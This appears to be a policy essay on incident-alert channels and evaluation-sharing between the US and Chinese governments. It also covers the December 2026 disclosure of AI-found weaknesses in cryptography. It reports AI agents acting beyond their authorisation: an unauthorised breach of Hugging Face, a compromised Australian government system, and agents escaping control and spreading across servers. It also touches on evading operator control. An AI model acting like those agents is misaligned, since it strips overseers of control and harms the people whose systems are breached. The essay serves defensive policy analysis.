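Delaying an alert leaves the ratio at four but gives the rival time to learn about the capability from other sources. If the laboratory has since released the model, and the rival's estimate has already risen to 90 per cent, the alert raises it only to about 97. A ratio of four has its greatest effect on a rival whose estimate starts at one in three, so the example above is close to the worst case. A delayed alert may still reveal that the laboratory had the capability earlier than the rival thought. It is also useless against an agent that is still running, although the recipient can learn from a delayed report how to prevent the next accident.

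Small leaks also add up. If the rival receives an alert under the fixed rule in five successive quarters and treats the alerts as independent evidence, the ratio becomes (80/60)⁵, or about 4.2. This raises the rival's estimate to 64 per cent, about the same as after a single alert under the old arrangement.

A real government would have to guess all these numbers, including its rival's starting estimate. The result depends heavily on how likely the rival thinks an alert would be if the capability did not exist, which is probably the number the government would know least about.

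### A warning without a method

In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies issued a public warning but withheld almost all the information behind it. Rival states could read the warning, though it was not addressed to them, and outsiders started drawing conclusions within hours.

The warning was about public-key cryptography, which lets two computers communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. RSA, one widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different mathematical problem and uses shorter keys. Sufficiently large quantum computers would break both, so the American standards agency, NIST, has published "post-quantum" standards to replace them.

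On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American government communications, told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the switch. In a statement the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the cryptography.

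Three days later came the joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. The companies disclosed that:

- their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models;
- the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed;
- the post-quantum standards did not share them;
- the findings had nothing to do with papers on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published a few days earlier.

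They did not identify the affected algorithms, and wrote that they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". A rival could use those dates to work out which generation of models first had the ability, and so how far behind its own models were.

The US government learned of the discovery first, and the companies consulted it on what to disclose and when. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, also received a briefing. The companies' statement mentions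 no contact with rival governments, which presumably learned of the discovery at the same time as the public.

On the day of the NSA's advisory, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda analyzed its list of algorithms that operators should look for on their systems (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). The list included all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, so it covered P-256, a smaller curve that websites use widely. It did not include RSA, and the NSA accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that someone had broken or seriously weakened 256-bit curves, probably with an attack that runs on ordinary computers. He reasoned that a quantum attack would pose little present danger without a breakthrough in quantum hardware, and the NSA had mentioned none.

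In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin reasoned that if RSA was still acceptable, AI systems had apparently made no progress on factoring, unless they had proved that factoring is inherently hard.

These inferences may be right, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA did not say anyone had broken the listed algorithms, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway. The NSA might have issued much the same list without any discovery, so the likelihood ratio is not far above one. Valsorda noticed a better clue. The NSA had previously advised against combining an older elliptic curve with a post-quantum method, but now allowed it because software for the combination was already widely available. This is good evidence that the agency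 was in a hurry, though it does not show which algorithm had failed.

People with inside information did not settle the matter. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) records that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, confirmed the briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) notes that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, with the caution that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. Prince's advice may only have been prudent, but within two days anyone reading these posts had a good idea of where to look for the problem.

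A foreign intelligence service could draw the same conclusions. From the official statements alone, it would learn that the weaknesses exist and that two laboratories had found them independently. It could reasonably infer that the discovery was not a fluke and direct its own mathematicians and models at the most likely target. This kind of leakage is hard to avoid because the name of the weak algorithm is useful to both defenders and attackers. By contrast, a satellite operator can learn which piece of debris is approaching without anyone else being able to use that knowledge as a weapon.

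Withholding the method did defenders little harm, since they needed to move to the post-quantum standards whatever the attack was. Withholding the names harmed them more, because an operator that could not switch at once needed to know whether RSA was safe in the meantime, and had to rely on the NSA's hints or on a blogger's reading of them. The vagueness also caused alarm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that filled with increasingly dire speculation. Constantin reported in *Prince* (2026) that Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low. By the weekend a US official was assuring reporters that people did not need to hoard food, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Soghoian worries most about organisations rushing the upgrade,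 which could take important systems down.

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July 2026 it published details of two attacks found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could show how capable its model was without putting anyone's data at risk. It evidently did not regard the capability itself as a secret, and in December the danger to users was probably a stronger reason for silence than the wish to hide what the models could do.

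### Where the comparison with orbit breaks down

France could confront the Americans about their unlisted satellites because it had a radar that could see them, but unreleased AI models can't be detected that way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists this difficulty of detection among the main objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. The same objection applies to comparing AI with satellites. The difficulty of detection also means that safety alerts about AI can reveal more. A rival is much less sure what a foreign laboratory has not released, so an alert can change its estimate a great deal, whereas a warning about a satellite that everyone already tracks hardly changes anyone's beliefs.

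The objection is weaker for models that companies have released. Some are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and test the model, and others are available as paid services. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025), and a government could test a rival's products in a similar way. An incident involving a released model is a good subject for a first exchange because the recipient can already find out much of what the alert would reveal. This does not help with unreleased models, including those that found the weaknesses announced in December.

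A second difference is that debris endangers everyone in the same orbits, while harm from AI may fall on one country, and a rival may even profit from it. A weakness in widely used cryptography threatens everyone's secrets, but a spy agency that finds it first can read other people's messages for as long as it keeps the weakness secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses that the companies reported, but nobody without access to classified information can answer that. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose the security flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

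Some AI failures could harm countries other than the one where they began. An agent that escapes control may end up on servers in any country, and RAND warns that a catastrophic AI accident in China could spread beyond its borders. Rivals have the most reason to warn each other about failures that neither could use against the other, and the least reason to report accidents that the other side could exploit. An alert system that treated both kinds alike would probably get honest reports only about the first.

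The third difference is that some AI safety research makes models more capable, while orbital data does not improve anyone's satellites. Safety research can also change how states behave. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

Much safety data, such as a definition of an incident or a method of measuring computing power, would not help a rival improve its models, as Bucknall and colleagues argue. Secrets also leak anyway. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even with security as tight as that project's, rival AI teams would stay close behind. If so, a state that shares a protective method gives up a lead it would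 soon have lost. But Ord's argument is about key ideas. It gives less reason to share working software or detailed test results, which a rival might take much longer to reproduce.

Washington shared with Moscow the early permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons. According to Jeffrey Ding's history of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz also reviews, more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Similarly, rivals may be able to share an AI safeguard that a government can describe in a few pages, but one that works only after engineers have adapted it to a particular model would require one side to show the other the model.

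## Incident alerts between governments

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Each government's summary of the agreement has one sentence about the channel. Trade officials had discussed the idea a few days earlier, alongside tariffs.

### From trade talks to a summit agreement

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Greer kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had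 consistently wanted to reopen the issue.

China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Delegations from the two countries had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, without announcing any joint result.

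The agreement itself came out of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one. They differ slightly:

| | American fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
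|---|---|---|
| Talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House says both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese text keeps "AI". "Super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid sending an alert could argue that an ordinary model's mistake does not qualify. The difference in wording is harmless if the negotiators mean the same thing by both terms.

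The governments also seem to want different things from the talks. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to use them to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

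The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that China's one-page statement on the summit gave few details. An AI error involving armed forces could therefore fall under either arrangement, or under neither if each office assumes the other is handling it.

### The exchange due in November

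Much remained open after the summit. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose. People on the Chinese negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short and that the November exchange would take up the specifics.

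According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what follows if a government fails to report. The commentary adds that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of cases, which depends on notifications. It also calls for more countries to have a say in AI governance, which is close to what Kratsios ruled out.

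*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include an exchange of testing methods and that the two sides had agreed on a direct alert channel. Under Bessent's idea, as described in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), either side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. The channel would be quite unlike the satellite service, because nearly every alert would concern something that had gone wrong in the sender's own country.

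Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping AI under human control. The account mentions neither the alert channel nor a session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, a term the Chinese account does not use.

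Bessent described a more specific result the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This principle concerns the use of force and does not help either government send or read an incident alert.

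It is unclear whether the planned exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The public statements from Shenzhen give no rules for the channel.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the threshold for an alert is undecided. The content of a notification is also undecided. EconoTimes adds that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what a government must do when an alert arrives. Staffing matters because trade officials negotiated the channel, and a finance ministry does not normally have technicians on duty overnight who can tell a company to disconnect its servers.

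### Three incidents from 2026

The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits such a channel more easily than the year's other incidents. Chinese companies also publish models there, so Chinese developers had reason to ask whether anyone had altered their files or obtained their access keys. Washington could have used an alert to tell Beijing when the activity began, that it was unauthorised, which kinds of account to check, and whether the agents were still active. It could have sent the alert as soon as OpenAI or Hugging Face informed the US government, and corrected it later.

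With such an alert, Beijing would have learned of the agents' abilities before the public did. The lasting loss would have been small, since the story came out anyway. But American officials could not have been sure in July that it would.

OpenAI also disclosed an incident involving an Australian government system. Australia was entitled to the first warning, and China was entitled to one only if the same agents could reach Chinese systems or if similar systems in China were exposed. An alert that named the Australian system would have shown a rival intelligence service where an ally was vulnerable. A useful alert to China could have described the type of system at risk without naming the country, and could have been sent only after Australia had secured its system. Even then, China might have guessed the victim from later news reports. An alert channel between two governments therefore needs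 a rule for incidents involving third countries, and probably those countries' consent.

The most dangerous of the three involved no breach. CNN reported that a false finding generated by AI had led American forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship. The Americans could not have sent an alert while they still believed the finding. Once they discovered the error, they could have told Beijing that their forces had acted on a mistake and had stopped the preparations. This would have been most useful if the Chinese had already noticed the preparations and were working out how to respond.

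It would also have been the most revealing message. China would have learned that American forces rely on AI for findings of this kind, that they were watching this particular ship, and how far they might go in acting on one false finding. If the Chinese had noticed nothing, the alert itself would have caused alarm. A brief message through military officers, saying only that American forces had no hostile intention towards the ship, would have been enough. The United States could have shared the lesson about the AI error at a later meeting.

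The Shenzhen principle would not by itself have prevented this, because a human is still involved in the decision when a commander orders an interception based on a false finding.

### Three older agreements

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were harassing each other at close range, and some had collided. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side, and it generally requires three to five days' notice of actions at sea that endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision or similar incident, each navy passes information to the other's naval attaché. Officers from both navies also meet every year to review incidents.

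These meetings are probably the part of the agreement most worth copying. Naval officers could argue about a near-collision months later, in private, with people who understood ship-handling. The agreement does not cover submerged submarines, which both navies most wanted to hide, so it does nothing to stop them colliding under water. An AI agreement could similarly leave out secret military systems, but then it would not cover accidents with those systems.

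The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was a response to the explosion at Chernobyl that April. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radioactivity. Under the convention, a state must notify others "forthwith" of an accident that has sent, or may send, enough radioactive material across a border that it could affect another state's safety. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The state then supplies the assumed cause, the expected spread of the material, and any protective measures taken or planned. Each party names a contact point that is available at all times. China and the United States are both parties.

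This duty applies only to accidents that could endanger other countries, but it covers military reactors, including those on submarines. A separate article covers accidents with nuclear weapons and says only that states "may" report them. The five recognised nuclear powers, including China and the United States, declared that they would do so voluntarily. The drafters secured a firm duty to report most accidents by leaving the reporting of weapons accidents optional.

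An equivalent agreement for AI would require each country to report incidents with civilian systems that may affect the other, and would leave military incidents to a voluntary declaration. The breach of Hugging Face would have to be reported, but the ship incident would be covered only by the declaration, so the agreement would be weakest where a misunderstanding could do the most harm. This is a serious defect, but there may be no agreement without it, since neither military is likely to accept an obligation to report its own AI failures to the other.

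In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. Staff on duty around the clock exchange mostly routine notices in fixed formats, for example about missile launches planned for the next day. Under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, the centres exchanged more than 25,000 notices. When Russia suspended its part in that treaty in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

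In 2013 the two governments also agreed to use the centres for questions about cyber incidents that might look like attacks. In 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. An AI channel would presumably carry accusations as well as warnings sooner or later. If it carried accusations often, the staff at either end might begin to treat every message as political.

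### What should trigger an alert

The American proposal's standard, a "national security event", lets the sender decide when to send an alert. It also means that a government sending any alert admits it considers the matter grave. A rule based on escapes from control is easier to apply but would produce many trivial alerts. The nuclear convention suggests a third test, which is whether the incident may affect the other country.

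A government left to its own judgement will tend to send too few alerts, because it bears the cost of sending and the rival gets most of the benefit. Let p be the chance that an incident affects the recipient's systems, and H the harm that an alert would then prevent. Checking its systems costs the recipient r, so it would like an alert whenever

p × H > r

The sender pays a cost C in embarrassment and leakage. It gains only a share s of the prevented harm, because some of that harm would have come back to it through connected networks, shared markets or retaliation. It sends an alert when

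p × s × H > C

If H = 100, r = 2, s = 0.2 and C = 5, the recipient wants to hear of anything with more than a 2 per cent chance of affecting it, but the sender keeps quiet until the chance reaches 5/(0.2 × 100), or 25 per cent.

Both governments can gain by promising to report at a threshold in between, such as 10 per cent. An alert at 15 per cent leaves the sender 2 worse off (5 − 0.15 × 20) and the recipient 13 better off (0.15 × 100 − 2). A government that receives as many such alerts as it sends therefore gains much more than it loses. The numbers are invented, and no official could estimate a probability that precisely in the first hours of an incident. But the example shows why it helps to fix a threshold in advance, and why that threshold should be lower than the one the sender would choose on the day.

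A written rule could require an alert when an AI system has acted outside its authorised limits and either

- may have reached, or may soon reach, systems in the other country, or
- may lead the other government to think that it is under attack.

The second condition covers incidents that do little damage but look hostile. A precedent is the 1971 US–Soviet agreement that requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

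Without an agreed threshold for alerts, governments can disagree about whether an incident required one, as the United States and China did over the Chinese space station. The United States did not alert China to the encounters because they did not meet its own criteria, which China rejected.

### A model alert

A conjunction data message gives an operator the predicted time and distance of a close pass between two objects, along with the sender's confidence, but does not identify the radar that detected them. An AI alert can likewise describe a hazard and the sender's confidence without revealing how the sender detected it. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

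| Field | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the activity began, and whether it continues | Began 3 March, 02:00 UTC; continuing |
| Systems at risk | The kinds of system the recipient should check | Public code repositories and the accounts of their users |
| Cause | Accidental, unauthorised or unknown | Unknown |
| Confidence | How sure the sender is of the two fields above | Systems at risk: high. Cause: low |
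| Protective action | What the recipient can do now | Replace access keys; check changes made since 3 March |
| Contact | A duty officer, a reference number and the time of the next update | Duty desk; update due in six hours |

"Accidental" here means that authorised staff lost control of the system while running it. "Unauthorised" means someone used it without permission, such as a thief or a rogue employee. The form has no box for a deliberate attack because no government would admit to one.

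The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what the confidence levels mean. "High" might mean a probability above 90 per cent and "low" one below 50 per cent. Without such definitions, whether officials wake their minister could depend on whether a translator chose "likely" or "possible".

The alert leaves out several things that a recipient would like to know:

- the developer and the name of the model
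- test scores and any details of the model's training
- the instructions and tools the agent had, and records of what it did
- how it got into a system or out of one
- which safeguard failed
- when and how the developer noticed
- the names of victims in third countries

The alert gives the time when the activity began, because a defender needs it to search its records. It leaves out the time of discovery, which would show how long an agent can act before its developer notices. A rival could use that knowledge to plan an attack of its own. This omission lets a government hide that it reported late, but the governments could discuss such questions once the incident is over, at a yearly meeting like that of the two navies.

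Withholding details of how a system was breached is harder to defend, because a recipient with the same weakness needs to fix it. The company that makes the faulty software is usually a better source for the fix than the government sending the alert, because it can publish the fix to all its customers at once. The alert can then point to it. Until a fix exists, the recipient may have to disconnect a system without knowing exactly why.

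If the model is already on public sale, the sender might name it, since the name reveals little and may help the recipient block the model. A sender that does this should do it every time, but then an alert without a name would reveal that the model is unreleased. The governments would have to choose between this small leak and a less useful alert.

Even these six fields reveal something, so the first message could describe the systems at risk only broadly. If the recipient finds signs of trouble, the duty officer could answer specific questions by telephone.

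### Hotlines that nobody answered

The record of emergency contact between Washington and Beijing is poor. The two governments agreed on a line between their presidents in 1998. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take his calls. A direct line between the defence ministries followed in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained that calls on the hotline rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

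Sceptics reasonably ask why an AI line would do better. A common explanation for the silence is that Chinese officers are not allowed to speak for their government until the leadership has decided its position, which takes too long in a crisis. More equipment would not solve that problem, nor would it stop Beijing from cutting off military contacts to show displeasure, as it did in 2022 over the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan.

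Written notices have worked somewhat better than calls made in a crisis. In September 2024 China told the United States in advance that it would test a long-range missile over the Pacific, and in 2025 its space agency wrote to NASA about a possible collision. A written alert is easier to handle because a duty officer can pass it to technicians without speaking for the government, and the technicians can protect their systems without replying. This may be enough for an alert about an escaped agent, but not when one side needs to know whether the other is about to shoot.

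Regular use also helps. Operators on the hotline between Washington and Moscow send each other test messages every hour, so they would notice a broken link before a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular communication between Washington and Beijing. The least demanding start would be a rule that the recipient sends an automatic acknowledgement within an hour, and a monthly exercise using an invented incident. If China did not acknowledge the exercises, the United States would at least find out before it needed an answer in a real incident.

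### False alerts and alerts that read like confessions

A government could deliberately send a false alert to make its rival shut down useful systems, or to see how the rival reacts. The recipient can protect itself by starting with easy, reversible measures, such as replacing keys, and by looking for signs of the incident in its own records. A sender that repeatedly raised false alarms would lose credibility. But many honest alerts will also be false alarms if the threshold is as low as 10 per cent, so a recipient would need many cases to tell a dishonest sender from a cautious one.

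A false alert would be more tempting as an alibi. A state that had deliberately broken into a rival's network could report that an AI agent had done it by accident. Suspicion of this kind already exists. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and American officials who believe this would doubt a Chinese alert that called a break-in accidental.

No wording can prevent a government from falsely claiming that an incident was an accident. But the governments can agree that an alert does not determine who is responsible or give the sender immunity. A false claim also carries some risk for the sender, because it records a time and a cause that the victim can later compare with its own evidence.

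An honest sender, in turn, has to worry that the receiver will use the alert against it. If the US government reported that an American company's agent might be inside Chinese servers, Chinese officials could treat the message as a confession to an attack, demand compensation, or publish it. The agreement could restrict publication and state that an alert is not an admission of fault. The nuclear convention already lets a state supply information in confidence. Such clauses would help most in minor incidents, because a government under public pressure after a serious one might ignore them.

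The sender also has to consider what happens if it says nothing. If Chinese engineers found the agent first and traced it to an American company, they would have little reason to believe a later claim that it was an accident. The Soviet Union was in this position after the Swedish measurements. An early alert therefore helps the sender most when the other side is likely to find out anyway, and in those cases self-interest may be enough to make the sender give one. It is less likely to be enough when the rival would probably never detect the incident.

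### Companies that report late

A government can alert others only to incidents it knows about. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, and the law would not necessarily have made it report to officials any faster. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules on cyber incidents in general, in force since November 2025, are much stricter and give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident.

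Delays at each step add up. If a developer takes two days to notice an incident and the full 15 days to report it, and officials take two more to decide whether to send an alert, the alert arrives after 19 days. If the report and the decision take one day each, it arrives after four. An agent that copies itself from server to server could do most of its damage before either alert arrives, but after four days defenders can still find fresh traces.

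Governments could require companies to send a first report within a day, using the same six fields as the alert, so that officials would have little to rewrite. They could also promise not to punish a company for what it reports promptly, and penalize failure to report. Lawyers will still advise companies to wait until they are sure of the facts. The option to enter "unknown" as the cause may help, since a company can truthfully choose it on the first day.

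California might be able to act before the federal government. Jerry McNerney, a state senator there, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China could be slow and that the state could try out arrangements and build trust before others joined. Many of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so a shorter deadline in its law would apply to them. But a state cannot conduct foreign policy, so an alert to the Chinese government would still have to go through the federal government.

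### Protecting the American lead

Bessent, who proposed the alert channel, also thinks American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Members of an unofficial dialogue put more weight on the dangers the two countries share. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre in Beijing, have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Two leading participants, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2020 that the two countries could reduce the risks from AI together. The Tsinghua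 centre's later commentary on the breach of Hugging Face took a similar view. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts at Brookings were discussing practical next steps in October 2026.

The two camps disagree less about alerts than they appear to. A technical lead does not stop an American agent from escaping, and it does not help Chinese officials tell an escape from an attack. A six-field alert contains nothing that would help a Chinese laboratory train a better model. The channel has not reduced competition so far, either. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and the presidents still met.

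People who prioritize keeping the American lead have a better argument, based on how many alerts each side would send. The United States has more of the most capable models, so it would probably send more alerts than it received. The earlier example counted each extra alert sent as a loss of 2 and each alert received as a gain of 13, so a government that sent more than six or seven alerts for each one it received would lose by keeping the promise. An American official who expected such a ratio would want a higher threshold for sending alerts. But this calculation leaves out the sender's benefit from alerts about incidents that Beijing might mistake for an American attack. In those incidents, the country with the most agents at large gains the most if its rival reads and believes its alerts.

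## Exchanging evaluation methods and results

Bessent said in November that the American and Chinese governments would exchange testing methods for AI. That could mean holding a seminar on how often to repeat a test or handing over the test itself. The risks are so different that the negotiators need to settle early which one they mean.

### Four things a government could hand over

A government that tests AI models could share its general testing method, the test questions, the scores, or the safeguards that developers adopted afterwards. A hacking test in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much these differ. UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its American counterpart. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about twenty machines.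 A model has to complete 32 steps to finish it, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The general method includes how many attempts a model gets, how much text it may process in each, and how the testers count its progress. The two institutes published all of this, and none of it makes a model better at hacking. But the instructions and tools used to elicit a model's abilities could help a rival, which can use them on its own models. A government can describe the test without including those instructions and tools.

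In this case, the questions are the network itself, including its planted weaknesses and the route through them. A developer with a copy could train its model on the network, rewarding it for each completed step. A developer could also include the material in its training data by accident. Either way, the model's next score would partly reflect memory, and the government that wrote the test could no longer rely on it. In biology, the questions themselves can be dangerous, because a question that only an expert can answer may, along with its answer, teach a novice something harmful. Once a government has shared its questions, it cannot take them back and can only write new ones.

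Nobody can learn to hack from evaluation scores, but the scores reveal what a model can do, as the earlier comparison of safety data showed. They become less useful to a rival as the model ages. A score for an unreleased model may be the best evidence a rival has of that model's capabilities, but a score for last year's model is of little use to a rival that can already buy a better one.

The safeguards a developer adopts after a test are often the most useful thing for the recipient to learn about, and the risk of sharing them depends on how they work. A developer can reveal that it removed certain material from the training data without weakening its own model, but an attacker can learn what a filter looks for from a precise description of it. Safeguards can also reveal a test's result. If a developer suddenly restricts a model's hacking functions after a test, a rival can guess how the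 test went.

### The case for sharing methods

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, makes the most developed recent proposal in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would decide for its own reasons how to make its models safe, and the two would exchange information that helps both do it better. Methods of testing for new dangers, such as a model's ability to discover novel pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator's control, would be some of the most valuable information to share.

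Sheehan accepts that learning to test for an ability can come close to learning to build it, and proposes favouring techniques that add a lot of safety and little capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. If direct technical exchanges still looked too risky, officials could discuss testing in broader terms.

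The talks would also help each side judge how well the other understands the danger. An American specialist can usually tell from a few follow-up questions whether anyone on the Chinese side has thought hard about a risk, which an official's assurance that Beijing takes it "very seriously" cannot show by itself. Without such contact, Sheehan argues, leaders in both countries will assume that the other side is neglecting safety to win. The Americans could also learn from China, which already requires models to be registered and tested, and whose laboratories may produce future advances in testing.

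Some supporters of dialogue want it because it leaks information about the other side. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talks are how Americans get to see China's successes and failures in AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she asked whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese delegation that read the remark would have good reason to stick to brief, prepared statements.

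The main objection to Sheehan's rule is that nobody can reliably measure the ratio of safety to capability in advance. His figures are an illustration, and he does not explain how officials would arrive at real ones. Even the small number is hard to measure. Suppose a model passes 32 per cent of the tasks in a test of 41, and a technique raises its true success rate by two percentage points. If testers compare the model with and without the technique on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

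√(2 × 0.32 × 0.68/41) ≈ 0.10

or about ten percentage points. An improvement of two points would disappear in the noise. To bring the standard error down to one point, the testers would need about 4,350 tasks in each set. They could manage with fewer by giving both versions the same tasks, but few tests of dangerous abilities are anywhere near that size.

The larger number has a different problem. "25 per cent safer" presumably means that the model fails a quarter less often in a given amount of use. If its owner then uses it a third more, the number of failures is back where it started:

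0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1

If a recipient's model fails a quarter less often per use but the recipient uses it twice as much, total failures rise by half. RAND compares this to seat belts and brakes that let a driver go faster. Laboratory tests cannot measure the extra use because it depends on what the recipient decides to do with a safer model.

Some capability gains also appear only later. For example, research into the inner workings of models eventually inspired more efficient designs, but a test on the day it was shared would have shown no gain.

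These are good reasons to distrust any precise ratio, but officials can often manage without one. It is plainly safe to share advice on how to report margins of error, but not a set of hacking exercises with solutions. The ratio matters only for techniques in between, and it makes sense to hold those back at first because a state cannot reverse a disclosure. RAND would start with subjects further from the technology, such as where to set the thresholds for dangerous abilities and how to run a testing institute. It concedes that sharing even these could encourage a rival to deploy more AI, but the exchange would at least leave out the most sensitive technical details.

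### What governments learn without asking

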